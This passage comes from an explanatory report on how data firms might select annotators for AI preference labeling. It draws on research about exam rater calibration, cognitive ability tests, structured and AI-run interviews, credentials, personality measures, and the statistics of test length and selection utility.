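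This result, which Suto and Nádas published in full with Bell in 2011, does not necessarily contradict Palermo's. All of Palermo's raters had at least a four-year degree, so the data can't show whether people without one would have done worse. Palermo also points out that the biology study kept people who failed to meet the qualifying standard, whereas a real exam board would have turned them away. Education may help people meet that standard without making much difference among those who do.

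Choi and Wolfe found a similar pattern with training. An extra session with a mentor raised raters' accuracy on calibration essays by about 6%, but had a smaller effect on their accuracy on the essays used to check them during real work. The researchers could attribute this difference to the calibration test, which had already kept less accurate raters out of the real work. Similarly, a data firm that gives every applicant a good test may gain little by also requiring a graduate degree. It would still need specialists for material that other people can't understand, but the exam studies mostly concern schoolwork and provide little evidence about how to choose those specialists.

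### How long calibration lasts

Exam companies often repeat the calibration test before every shift because raters' standards can drift. This takes paid time, and experienced raters may not need it so often. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters each score up to 630 essays from one of two types of essay task. The effect of calibration on the first day appeared to last at least three days of scoring. The researchers concluded that less frequent calibration was unlikely to reduce accuracy, although the type of task may make a difference. They cautioned that the study's mix of good and bad essays may not match what raters see in real work.

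A newcomer might forget sooner, and so might someone who takes a long break. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou examined ten years of scores from 104 raters on a Finnish speaking test and found that raters who skipped scoring sessions were more likely to become inconsistent. The same could happen to annotators who wait weeks between projects, so a firm should probably test them again when they return, even if the guidelines haven't changed.

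### Which annotation work is similar enough

Exam scoring most resembles projects in which annotators apply a detailed guideline and grade one answer at a time, as Fowler did on a scale of 1 to 5. A data firm could copy the whole procedure for these projects, from training to hidden checks. Attali's results suggest that the firm could start by giving annotators immediate feedback on about 20 examples, and that it need not limit recruitment to people who have done similar work.

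Annotators have some disadvantages compared with essay raters. The raters in Palermo's study qualified for particular questions and then scored many answers to each. An annotator may see a new question in every conversation, so a short test covers less of the job. Annotation guidelines also have to be more general. Some of Palermo's exam questions had their own rubrics, while others shared one with all questions of the same type and grade range. Errors were about .04 points larger, or a quarter of the average error, on the questions with shared rubrics. Palermo suggests that shared rubrics gave raters less guidance, but also that these questions, which tested writing quality, were more subjective.

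Pairwise comparisons resemble exam scoring a little less, because an annotator's general severity doesn't affect them. The firm can still test applicants against experts' choices, but it should expect less benefit from training that mainly teaches how good an answer must be to earn a 4 rather than a 3.

All these methods require someone with the authority to decide the correct score. An exam board has that authority because it sets the standard students must meet, and a developer has it for its own rules about, say, medical advice. Neither has it for matters of taste, such as which of two jokes is funnier. Immediate feedback on the "correct" joke would teach annotators to report the experts' sense of humor instead of their own.

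## Cognitive ability tests for annotators

Suto and Nádas suggested that general academic ability helps people follow scoring instructions. If so, a data firm could test that ability directly instead of asking for a degree. General mental ability (GMA) tests are cheap, and a firm can use the same test for every project, whereas it has to rebuild a trial task for each one. Researchers have tried short cognitive tests on crowd workers with some success, but the tests mostly measured abilities narrower than GMA, and the workers did not choose between chatbot answers.

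### What a GMA test contains and why it might work

A typical GMA test mixes questions about words, numbers and patterns. An applicant might pick the word closest in meaning to "candid", work out how long four people need for a job that takes three people two hours, and find the next shape in a series. The Wonderlic has 50 questions and a 12-minute time limit. The total score is the estimate of GMA, and the questions don't have to resemble the job.

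According to Schmidt and Hunter, this score predicts performance mainly because people with higher GMA learn a job faster and end up knowing more about it. GMA also seems to help directly when the work is complex, because the worker has to solve unfamiliar problems or keep many facts in mind. This fits the earlier finding that GMA predicts performance much better in professional jobs than in unskilled ones.

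If the theory is right, ability should matter when an annotator compares two long answers about tax law and has to remember the claims in one while reading the other. It should also help with checking facts, since the annotator must work out what would confirm a claim and whether a source confirms it. When a developer changes its guidelines halfway through a six-week contract, ability should help annotators learn the new rules quickly. It should matter much less for deciding which of two jokes is funnier, or whether a warmer reply is more pleasant to read, because an honest answer only reports the annotator's reaction.

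### Experiments with crowdsourcing tasks

In *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues (2017) tested 24 people in a laboratory for up to two hours each. Each participant took eight timed tests published by ETS, four visual and four verbal, and did eight kinds of task that crowd workers often get, such as proofreading sentences and judging which of two buildings was taller. Participants' average test scores correlated .89 with their average task scores.

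No selection method in the earlier tables comes close to .89, and a firm shouldn't expect it in practice. The researchers also built statistical models to predict each person's performance on each kind of task. The predictions correlated .76 on average with actual performance when the models had used that person's results, but only .35 when they had not. Part of the .89 correlation may also reflect language skills, because no participant was a native English speaker and half the tests were verbal.

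The models were best at predicting who could classify birds and who could tell whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral. The bird result fits the theory, because participants first studied pictures and descriptions of four types of bird and then had to apply what they had learned, much as annotators do with a new guideline. But proofreading, which should depend on verbal ability, was one of the two worst-predicted tasks, and with 24 people the ranking of tasks is not very reliable.

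Few online workers would sit through two hours of tests. Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020), in *CrowdCog*, therefore used five quick ones that had worked in a 2019 experiment with 102 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk:

| Test | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Stroop | Names the color of a word, such as "blue" printed in green |
| Flanker | Reports which way the middle arrow points when the arrows around it may point the other way |
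| Task switching | Switches between judging whether a letter is a vowel and whether a number is even |
| N-back | Says whether a letter matches the one shown three steps earlier |
| Pointing | Clicks on identical squares while remembering which ones are already done |

In the 2019 experiment, the five tests together took 6.2 minutes on average. The workers then spent about 37 minutes on five kinds of task: judging the sentiment of sentences, counting infected blood cells, finding objects in paintings, proofreading, and transcribing George Washington's papers. Workers' average test scores correlated .47 with their average task scores. On the sentiment task, the half of the workers predicted to perform best were right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the other half. Age, gender and level of education made no significant difference to task performance.

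The same workers also tended to rank high in the predictions for different tasks. When the researchers selected the better half for each task separately, 11 of the 102 workers qualified for all five tasks and 18 for none. If the selections had been unrelated, about three workers would have qualified for all five and about three for none. A general ability could produce this pattern, but so could a general tendency to work carefully.

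*CrowdCog* used the tests to decide who got which work. It involved 574 workers in five groups and dropped the proofreading task. Members of the baseline group chose their own tasks. In another group, a worker could do a task only if the test results predicted an accuracy above 50%. A third group had no cognitive tests, but every member had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more. Their average accuracy was as follows:

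| Task | Workers chose (baseline) | Cognitive tests decided | Screened on work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 58.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Counting | 57.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Objects in paintings | 65.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcription | 69.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

Hettiachchi and colleagues summarize the improvement over the baseline as 5% to 20%. The task averages range more widely, from less than one percentage point for transcription to almost 25 for sentiment. When workers saw a recommendation but could ignore it, accuracy rose by 20 points for sentiment but fell by 7 for transcription.

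Ability may not account for all of the gain. The researchers ran the groups at different times and did not assign workers to them at random. In the group selected by cognitive tests, 176 of the 239 people who started never got a task. Of those 176, 156 left after two tests or fewer, while 72% of the people who finished all five got some work. The procedure therefore also favored persistent people, whereas the baseline group did not have to take the tests. A fairer comparison would have given everyone the tests and then ignored the results for half the people.

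Screening on work history did about as well overall as the cognitive tests and much better on transcription, at no extra cost, but it excludes newcomers, however able they are. The cognitive tests were expensive for such a small project. Three answers per question from workers selected by the tests were more accurate than nine from the baseline group, at nearly the same total cost ($48.31 and $49.14), but $31.93 of the $48.31 went to testing. That expense would be minor for a firm that gave each worker weeks of labeling.

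### Verbal ability and judgments about text

In *Effects of objective and subjective competence*, Samimi, Ravana and colleagues studied a task closer to reading chatbot answers than counting blood cells is. They asked 154 crowd workers whether web documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared their answers with those of expert assessors. After every four documents, the workers took a ten-word vocabulary test, choosing a synonym for each word from four options.

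The researchers discarded any set of four judgments that came with a vocabulary score of 3 or less, since guessing gives 2.5 on average. In the remaining 319 sets, vocabulary scores correlated .32 with accuracy. Workers who scored 9 or 10 agreed with the experts 76% of the time (.57 when corrected for chance), and those who scored 4 to 8 agreed 62% of the time (.30 when corrected). Expert assessors typically agree with one another on 70 to 80% of such judgments, so the high scorers were close to the practical limit.

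The true relationship may be stronger than .32, because four documents are a very short test of accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run would get two or more of the four wrong about 35% of the time.

Careless clicking can't explain much of this gap, although it could produce the same pattern, since people who guess at vocabulary probably guess at relevance too. About 22% of pure guessers would score 4 or more and pass the filter. Even if all 81 discarded sets came from guessers, only about 23 more would be among the 156 sets in the low-scoring group. If their relevance judgments were right half the time, removing them would raise the group's accuracy from 62% to about 64%. Milder inattention could still account for some of the remaining gap.

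Samimi and colleagues found that workers' opinions of their own knowledge were a poor guide to their accuracy. Workers who claimed extensive knowledge of a topic were right 60% of the time, compared with 66% for those who claimed minimal knowledge. OpenAI asked InstructGPT applicants to name the kinds of sensitive speech they could identify, and this finding is a reason to check such claims with a few test items.

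### Do the results apply to preference labels?

All these tasks had an answer key, so ability tests may predict only how well people find the keyed answer. The large gain on sentiment is weak evidence that ability also helps with tone, which the theory did not lead us to expect, because some of the sentences were sarcastic. Recognizing "Absolutely adore it when my bus is late" as a complaint requires comprehension. The experiment did not test matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot should joke about the bus. On a project like Katya's, a firm might therefore use a verbal test to find people who notice that a reply is condescending, but not to decide how formal the replies should be.

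The five short tests also measure the ability to ignore distractions, hold information in mind and switch between rules, which is related to GMA but not the same. Someone who is tired or watching television will also do badly on a test that allows 3.5 seconds per item. In the 2019 experiment, workers took the tests and did the tasks in one session, so a distracted worker would have scored poorly on both. Testing people on one day and measuring their work a week later would better show how much of the correlation comes from lasting ability.

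Some evidence suggests that objective tests can help select annotators for subjective work. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) gave 10 experts and 10 crowd workers short visual and auditory tests with definite answers, then had them annotate engagement, which has no definite answers. The tests predicted who would be a reliable annotator with 80% accuracy, or about 16 of the 20 people. The experts were also more reliable than the crowd workers, so the tests may have worked partly by telling the two groups apart. The result supports using such tests to find consistent annotators, not necessarily accurate ones.

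Written instructions may matter more to annotators' agreement than who the annotators are. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 165 crowd workers sort political texts into categories and compared their choices with those of three doctoral students. More educated workers agreed with the students slightly more often, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared workers on the same task, and political knowledge did not reliably predict agreement. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook with clearer rules and examples, the crowd workers' agreement with one another rose from .05 to .36 on Krippendorff's alpha. Only 10 and 12 people used the two versions, and neither education nor political knowledge is the same as general mental ability. Still, a firm whose annotators disagree should probably review its guidelines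 before buying an ability test.

### Who judges other people accurately?

Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied the related question of what makes someone a good judge of other people. In a typical experiment, participants watch videos of people at work and rate their performance, and researchers compare the ratings with experts' scores. Many of these studies use Cronbach's measures of accuracy, described earlier.

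De Kock, Lievens and Born (2018) reviewed 54 such studies in *The profile of the 'Good Judge' in HRM*. Across 14 samples with 1,645 people, cognitive ability correlated .18 with accuracy, while personality traits averaged .04. If .18 also held for annotators and a firm hired the better-scoring half of applicants, 56% of its hires would be above-median judges, compared with 50% if it hired at random.

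The figure is probably somewhat low, because most participants were college students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, and the researchers did not correct for this or for measurement error. However, four fifths of the studies took place in laboratories. In one workplace study, *Judging Performance*, managers with higher GMA gave their staff ratings that agreed more with other people's. GMA correlated .15 with agreement with the employees' peers, and .30 with agreement with a combination of peers, subordinates and the employees themselves. These correlations are useful support, although they measure agreement rather than accuracy.

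A test of dispositional reasoning, which is an understanding of how traits appear in behavior and which situations bring them out, did better than general ability. It correlated .31 with accuracy in eight samples. An annotation firm could adapt the idea by describing a user and asking applicants how that user would probably react to a particular reply. This would be closer to the job than a number series, but it would need its own answer key, and the .31 correlation might not carry over.

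Higher cognitive ability may not always make annotators more accurate. De Kock and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which 90 people rated five videotaped workers. Moderately intelligent participants were more accurate than the least intelligent ones, and generally more accurate than the most intelligent ones. If that holds for annotation, a firm should use the test to reject very low scorers and ignore differences near the top, but a single experiment of this size can't settle the question. De Kock and colleagues also expect ability to matter more when there is more information to process, which would support using the test to hire annotators for long answers, but they list this as a question for future research.

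### What an ability test adds to a trial task

A trial task already measures some of the same ability, since applicants have to read, reason and learn rules to do well on it. The formula for combining two predictors shows how much is left for a separate test to add. Suppose the trial task has a validity of .33, the average for work samples, and correlates .38 with a GMA test. The table uses the two recent estimates of GMA's validity, .31 and the .22 from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, and assumes that the firm hires half its applicants:

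| Selection method | Combined validity | Above-median performers per 100 hired |
|---|---|---|
| Trial task alone | .33 | 61 |
| With a GMA test of validity .31 | .39 | 63 |
| With a GMA test of validity .22 | .35 | 61 |

At best, the firm gets about two more good annotators in every hundred, and at the lower estimate about one more in every two hundred. The test would add nothing if its validity were only .33 × .38, or about .13. These estimates agree with *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, which found that dropping the GMA test usually makes little difference. Differences in average scores between demographic groups make the test harder to justify for such a small gain.

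For a single project, ten more trial comparisons are probably a better use of the applicant's time than a test of general cognitive ability. If the work needs a particular skill, the firm can test that skill instead. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), students who had passed a placement test in mathematics and English reading judged a language model's answers to math problems.

Applicants who take the tests at home can also cheat by giving vocabulary or reasoning questions to a chatbot. The fast tests in *CrowdCog* leave little time for that, but they are the least informative about reasoning.

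A GMA test makes more sense for a firm that keeps its annotators and moves them between projects. A trial task on medical advice reveals little about how someone will handle next month's guidelines for computer code, but a general test might reveal more. The study of Navy recruits described earlier gives some support to this, because the Navy's written tests still predicted performance after the lesson scores no longer did.

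## Interviews, credentials and personality measures

Katya says the firm screened her with an interview rather than an ability test. That is a reasonable choice if the firm uses a structured interview, because structured interviews predict job performance better on average than GMA tests do. Unstructured interviews predict it less well than either.

### What structure adds

An interview is structured to the extent that its questions come from a job analysis, every applicant gets them in the same order, and interviewers score each answer on a scale with written examples, called anchors. In stricter versions, two or more interviewers score separately before they discuss the applicant.

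Standard questions, anchored rating scales and separate scoring each remove some error. If an interviewer asks one applicant about hobbies and another about a disagreement with a manager, the gap between their scores partly reflects the questions. Anchors keep the standard from shifting after a very good or very bad applicant. Suppose an interview would correlate .50 with performance if it were scored without error, but one interviewer's scores have a reliability of only .50. The correlation falls to .35. Averaging the scores of two interviewers who work separately raises the reliability to .67 and the correlation to .41. If the second interviewer hears the first one's opinion before scoring, their scores will share some errors and part of that gain will be lost.

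Sackett and colleagues count "tell me about a time when" questions as samples of behavior, though less direct than a work sample test. They could not tell from existing research whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants as for experienced ones. This matters for preference annotation because many applicants have never done it.

### A question for annotators

An interviewer could ask: "Tell me about a time when you had to apply a rule that you disagreed with. What did it require, what would you have preferred, and what did you do?" Applicants don't need annotation experience to answer. A former teacher might talk about a school's penalty for late essays:

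| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | Gives no specific case, or quietly ignored the rule | "I didn't take marks off if I liked the essay" |
| 3 (adequate) | Followed the rule in a specific case, but did nothing about the problem | Took the marks off, though it seemed unfair |
| 5 (strong) | Explains both the rule and the objection, followed the rule consistently, and told someone who could change it | Took marks off every late essay, and showed the head of department two cases where the rule had punished illness |

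Scores of 2 and 4 are for answers in between. The interviewer should ask every applicant the same follow-up questions, such as who else knew about the problem, because details are harder to invent than a general story.

The policy-dependent pairs in the example trial task test more directly than the interview whether someone can apply a rule they dislike. The interview adds some evidence of whether the person would report a bad rule. These anchors would be wrong for a project meant to record annotators' own preferences, because they reward people for setting those preferences aside.

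### How data firms interview applicants

Mercor calls its AI interview "the standard and only method for screening talent". The interview usually takes about 20 minutes. Software asks questions specific to the role, transcribes the answers and evaluates them. Some interviews cover the applicant's experience in depth, while others test language or reasoning. Mercor reuses the result for any other application that requires the same interview.

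Mercor uses other methods for at least some jobs. Applicants for its *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing, which pays $50 to $60 an hour, submit a résumé, talk with the AI interviewer for three minutes, and then complete a short paid assessment. Three minutes leaves time for only a few answers, so the paid assessment probably provides more useful evidence.

Software can easily ask everyone the same questions, but other parts of Mercor's procedure make the results less comparable. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. Mercor asks them to save retakes for technical problems and lets hiring managers see how many they use, but someone who gets the same questions again has had time to prepare. The interviewer may also interrupt after a long silence, which could penalize people for thinking before they answer, a good habit in an annotator. Mercor says the interview makes evaluation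 consistent and fair, but its guide gives no figures on whether people who score well produce better labels.

The data firm micro1 combines an interview with a sample of the work. According to its *How the AI interview works*, an AI recruiter named Zara asks open-ended and scenario questions, and applicants for annotator roles also do a "human data exercise". micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts*, written for clients, describes an annotation assessment that applicants take in their specialty after the interview.

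### A field experiment with AI interviewers

In the largest experiment on AI interviews, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main comparison between human and AI interviewers covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

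The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

Among applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the company's recruiters had predicted lower-quality interviews from the AI.

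Recruiter leniency alone does not seem to explain the increase in offers. Recruiters did give higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, mostly by moving people from low scores to medium ones, but leniency alone should have produced weaker hires. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers were no less productive.

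The improvement may not all come from better interviews. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test when the AI had done the interviewing, which could have improved their decisions by itself. The AI was only slightly more thorough, with 42% of its interviews comprehensive by the researchers' measure, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. It also had technical problems in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI.

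The experiment is good evidence that an AI can conduct a structured interview without harming recruitment, but it provides much less evidence about how to choose good judges. Staying for a month is valuable in a call center and on a six-week labeling contract, but an annotator can stay for all six weeks and still judge poorly, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

### Experiments at a data firm

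Two smaller experiments took place at micro1, though for technical roles rather than annotation. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared recruiters who saw only résumés and an automated résumé score with recruiters who also saw a report on an AI interview. Two of the four researchers work at micro1.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly decided whether a recruiter would see each applicant's report. Recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager who didn't know which group a candidate came from held the final interview. Among shortlisted candidates, 46% of those whose reports recruiters had seen passed the final interview, compared with 29% of the others. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so the true benefit could be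 close to zero or about twice as large.

The second experiment tested the AI interview in a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and 19 in the AI group passed, compared with 12 in the other. With so few finalists, chance could plausibly explain the gap.

Passing the final interview is also a questionable criterion, because someone who speaks confidently about programming may do well in both interviews and still write poor code. Robertson and Kandola gave a similar warning about judging one set of exercises by another. Aka and colleagues had no data on job performance, and they compared interviews with résumés rather than with a work sample. A data firm needs to know whether an interview improves on a trial task, which is harder than improving on a résumé.

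The AI reports were most useful for candidates with short careers. Using older data from 183 roles, the researchers built models to predict who would pass the final interview. They measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen candidate who passed a higher rank than one who failed. Adding the AI report raised this from 62% to 79% for junior candidates, and from 78% to 86% for the rest. The reports could also be especially useful for new annotators, whose résumés have little to do with labeling.

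Only a quarter of those invited to the interview in the second experiment completed it. Dropping out had little relation to a candidate's predicted chance of passing. Five months later, the researchers checked the LinkedIn profiles of some applicants. About 22% of those who had completed the interview reported a new job, compared with 16% of those who had not. This suggests that the interview partly selects people who are looking hard for work.

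Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied interviews in which applicants record their answers and software assesses them. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring such an interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and deterred the most qualified people most. A firm that studies only the people who finish its interview will miss this loss. 凤凰网 reports that Katya found Mercor's first request to turn on her camera so suspicious that she closed the tab, and that she did the interview only weeks later, when she still had no job.

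### When a credential matters

Data firms often advertise their experts' impressive résumés. Even in its generalist listing, Mercor asks for current or recent master's studies, or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" and two to three years of experience. These credentials are a weak sign of how well someone will do general work. Among the exam raters described earlier, those with graduate degrees were no more accurate than those with bachelor's degrees.

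A credential matters more when an answer contains an error that other people can't see. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of medical answers. In ten of the pairs, the more fluent answer gives a dangerous dose. A physician notices eight of the ten, while a person without medical training notices one. On the other 90 pairs, both choose the better answer 80% of the time:

| | Right on 90 ordinary pairs | Right on 10 pairs with a dangerous dose | Total |
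|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| One lay annotator | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| Majority vote of five lay annotators | 85 | 0 | 85 |

If the lay annotators' errors are independent, a vote among five of them has higher total accuracy than the physician but misses almost every dangerous dose. This is because voting raises accuracy on questions that most of them get right and lowers it on questions that most get wrong. A firm that looked only at total accuracy might conclude that it didn't need physicians. It should measure accuracy on dangerous errors separately and send the relevant questions to people who can recognize those errors.

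Software can do some of the checking of code, so a programmer's judgment is most useful when both answers contain working code but one, for example, leaves customers' passwords exposed. The credential also has to fit the question. A heart surgeon may know little about doses for infants, and neither a medical license nor a programming career shows that someone can judge whether a reply sounds condescending.

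Applicants' own lists of skills need checking. In the programming experiment, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings. But both sets of ratings relied on the same conversations, so they can't show whether a nervous applicant knew more than the answers revealed.

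Firms also check identities and records. iMerit's *Profile Validity Policy* describes comparing applicants with their LinkedIn profiles. Mercor says its background checks may include criminal records and, for finance and legal roles, professional disciplinary databases. These checks can catch an impostor or a disbarred lawyer. To find out whether a real lawyer notices mistakes in legal advice, a firm should include known mistakes in the trial task.

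### Conscientiousness and honesty

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organized and dependable, predicts job performance better than the other four "Big Five" personality traits. When the questions are about behavior in general, Sackett and colleagues give average validities of .21 for conscientiousness and .06 to .11 for the others. Questions about behavior at work predict performance better, with an average validity of .25 for conscientiousness that doesn't detectably vary between settings.

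Such a test might identify people who will read the fortieth answer as carefully as the first, but it probably won't identify those who know which answer is better. In the research on judging other people, personality traits were almost unrelated to accuracy. The results for crowd workers are somewhat more encouraging. In *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2012), Gabriella Kazai, Jaap Kamps and Natasa Milic-Frayling reported that workers who scored higher on openness and conscientiousness tended to be more accurate in judging whether documents were relevant to a search.

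Job applicants have a reason to exaggerate on personality tests. They can easily see which answer to "I always check my work" is preferred, and can ask a chatbot about the less obvious questions. Some exaggerate more than others, which changes the ranking. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places and 50 of them give the ideal answer to every question. Those 50 will take half the places, however careless they are. Most validity studies tested current employees, who have less reason to fake, so the published figures may overstate how well the tests work in hiring.

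Integrity tests have the same problem. Some contain direct questions about dishonest behavior and attitudes to it, while others measure related personality traits. Their average validity is higher than that of conscientiousness tests, but it varies a great deal between settings. In annotation, the most important forms of dishonesty might be letting a chatbot choose the labels or letting someone else use the account. A firm can sometimes check for these directly. Mercor's *ID Verification* requires a government ID and a short selfie video, usually each time someone accepts a new offer. This is better evidence of who is about to do the work than a promise not to share a password.

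### Biographical data

Questions about an applicant's past can be harder to fake, especially if the firm can verify the answers. A biodata form might ask how many long editing projects the applicant has finished, or how often a previous job involved applying written standards. Scoring keys based on earlier workers' performance have an average validity of .38, compared with .22 for "rational" keys, in which experts decide in advance what each answer is worth.

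A firm with thousands of annotators could build the better kind of key from its own records. It should then test the key on people whose data it did not use to build it. If 100 questions were unrelated to label quality, about five would still appear to predict it at the usual 5% significance level. A key that gave those five extra weight would seem useful in the original data but would not predict label quality among new applicants.

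## Test length, pass marks and the gain from selection

Once a data firm has chosen a test, it must decide how many items to use and how many an applicant needs to get right to pass. On a short test, luck can affect an applicant's score as much as skill does.

Suppose every item is a comparison with a known better answer. An applicant's true accuracy is the share of such items they would get right in the long run. If the items are independent and equally hard, the probability of exactly k right answers out of n is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where p is the true accuracy and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up these probabilities from the pass mark to a perfect score gives the chance of passing:

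| Test | Guesser (.50) | True accuracy .60 | True accuracy .75 | True accuracy .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, pass mark 8 | 5% | 17% | 53% | 93% |
| 10 items, pass mark 9 | 1% | 5% | 24% | 74% |
| 30 items, pass mark 24 | 0.1% | 2% | 35% | 97% |

Raising the pass mark on the short test keeps out weak applicants but also rejects a quarter of the best ones. Tripling the length keeps out even more weak applicants and rejects almost none of the best. Applicants in the middle do worse on the long test because their true accuracy is below the 80% pass mark, and a longer test gives them less chance of passing by luck. If the firm would be happy to hire them, it could set the mark at 22 out of 30, which would admit 67% of them and 9% of applicants with a true accuracy of .60. Both figures are better than those for the ten-item test.

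Short tests do most harm when good applicants are rare. If 1,000 people apply online, 900 with a true accuracy of .60 and 100 with a true accuracy of .90, the ten-item test with a pass mark of 8 admits about 151 weak applicants and 93 strong ones, so most of the people who pass are weak. The 30-item test admits about 15 weak applicants and 97 strong ones. Retakes make the problem worse, because a person with a true accuracy of .60 who can try three different ten-item versions has a 42% chance of passing at least one.

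### Reliability and test length

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much a longer test improves reliability. If a test has reliability r and the firm makes it k times as long, the new reliability is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, tripling the length of a test with a reliability of .40 raises its reliability to 1.2/1.8, or .67. Doubling the length again raises it only to .80. The formula assumes that the new items are as good as the old ones and that applicants are still paying attention when they reach them.

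Reliability limits validity because a test can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. The limit is .63 for a reliability of .40 and .82 for .67. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the example of a test with a reliability of .50 and a validity of .40. Doubling the test's length raises its validity to .46. No length could raise it above .57 (.40/√.50), because adding items measures the same thing more precisely without making it more relevant to the job.

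Reliability also depends on how much applicants differ. Suppose their true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance between applicants is then .05², or .0025, while luck on a ten-item test adds a variance of about .021. The reliability is .0025 / (.0025 + .021), or .11. Even if the ten items were a perfect sample of the job, the test's validity could not exceed √.11, or about .33, which happens to be the average for work samples in the 2022 estimates. With 30 items, the limit rises to about .52. A ten-item test would have a reliability of .40 only if the standard deviation were more than 11 points.

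### Taylor-Russell tables

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that show how many good workers an employer will get by using a test. The employer first decides what counts as satisfactory work, then looks up the result using the test's validity, the selection ratio (the share of applicants admitted) and the base rate (the share of applicants who would do satisfactory work if all were admitted). The table of 100 applicants in the first section covers the case in which the selection ratio and the base rate are both 50%.

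For a base rate of 50%, a selection ratio of 20% and a validity of .35, *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* calculates that 70% of those admitted will be satisfactory. For every 100 applicants, the results are:

| | Would do satisfactory work | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 14 | 6 |
| Rejected | 36 | 44 |

The firm will notice the six bad hires but not the 36 good applicants it turned away. The open textbook *Usefulness of Selection Devices* explains that an employer knows how its hires perform, but knows only how many people it rejected. A stricter pass mark can therefore seem to have no drawback. The textbook defines the base rate as the share of current employees who perform successfully. If the firm already screens people, this share is probably higher than the share of applicants who would perform successfully.

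The same test helps less at other base rates. If only 10% of applicants are suitable, it raises the share of suitable hires to about 20%, so four in five are still unsuitable. If 90% are suitable, it raises the share to 97%.

Data firms often use more than one hurdle, such as Mercor's interview followed by a paid assessment. The same Taylor-Russell guide gives an example of two tests that correlate .30 with each other and have validities of .40 and .35. If applicants must score in the top half on both, 30% pass, and 71% of those are satisfactory. The better test alone would give 69% with a pass mark that admits the same 30%. Combining the two scores with the best weights would give 72%, because a strong score on one test could make up for a slightly weak score on the other. The second hurdle adds little quality here, but a cheap first stage can still save money on an expensive second one.

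Taylor and Russell's method treats everyone above the cutoff for satisfactory work as equally good. If the cutoff is 70% accuracy, an annotator at 71% counts the same as one at 90%. A firm needs a different calculation to estimate how much better its labels will be.

### How much accuracy a test adds

The Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula estimates the total value of a selection method compared with hiring at random:

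gain = N × T × r × SD × z − C

N is the number of people hired, T is how long they stay, and r is the test's validity. SD is the standard deviation of the value of people's work over one unit of time. z is the average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and C is the cost of testing all applicants.

If test scores follow a bell curve, the top 20% of applicants score 1.40 standard deviations above average. With a validity of .33, their average performance will be .33 × 1.40, or .46 standard deviations above the average for all applicants. If applicants' accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, this is a gain of 2.3 points, to 72.3%. Admitting 29 of 1,000 applicants, as the developers of instruction backtranslation did, would add 3.8 points. Schmidt and Hunter say employers usually hire 30 to 70% of applicants, which would add 1.9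 points at 30% and 0.8 points at 70%.

The 5-point standard deviation is an assumption. If annotators accounted for 3% of the variation in single labels, as raters did in Palermo's exam data, the standard deviation would be about 8 points and the gain from admitting the top 20% would be about 3.7 points.

Psychologists usually express the gain in money. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that the standard deviation of the value of people's work is at least 40% of average salary. The standard deviation of output is 19% of the average in unskilled and semiskilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional jobs. If annotators earn $4,000 a month, the test would be worth about $740 per person per month using the 40% figure, before the cost of testing.

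This figure is hard to justify for annotation because the formula assumes that each improvement in a person's work has the same value whatever colleagues do. That is roughly true of a salesperson, whose extra sale brings in money however well the rest of the team sells. But a correct label may add nothing if two colleagues would have outvoted the mistake, or if training the reward model on many labels would have averaged it out.

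### Buying more labels instead

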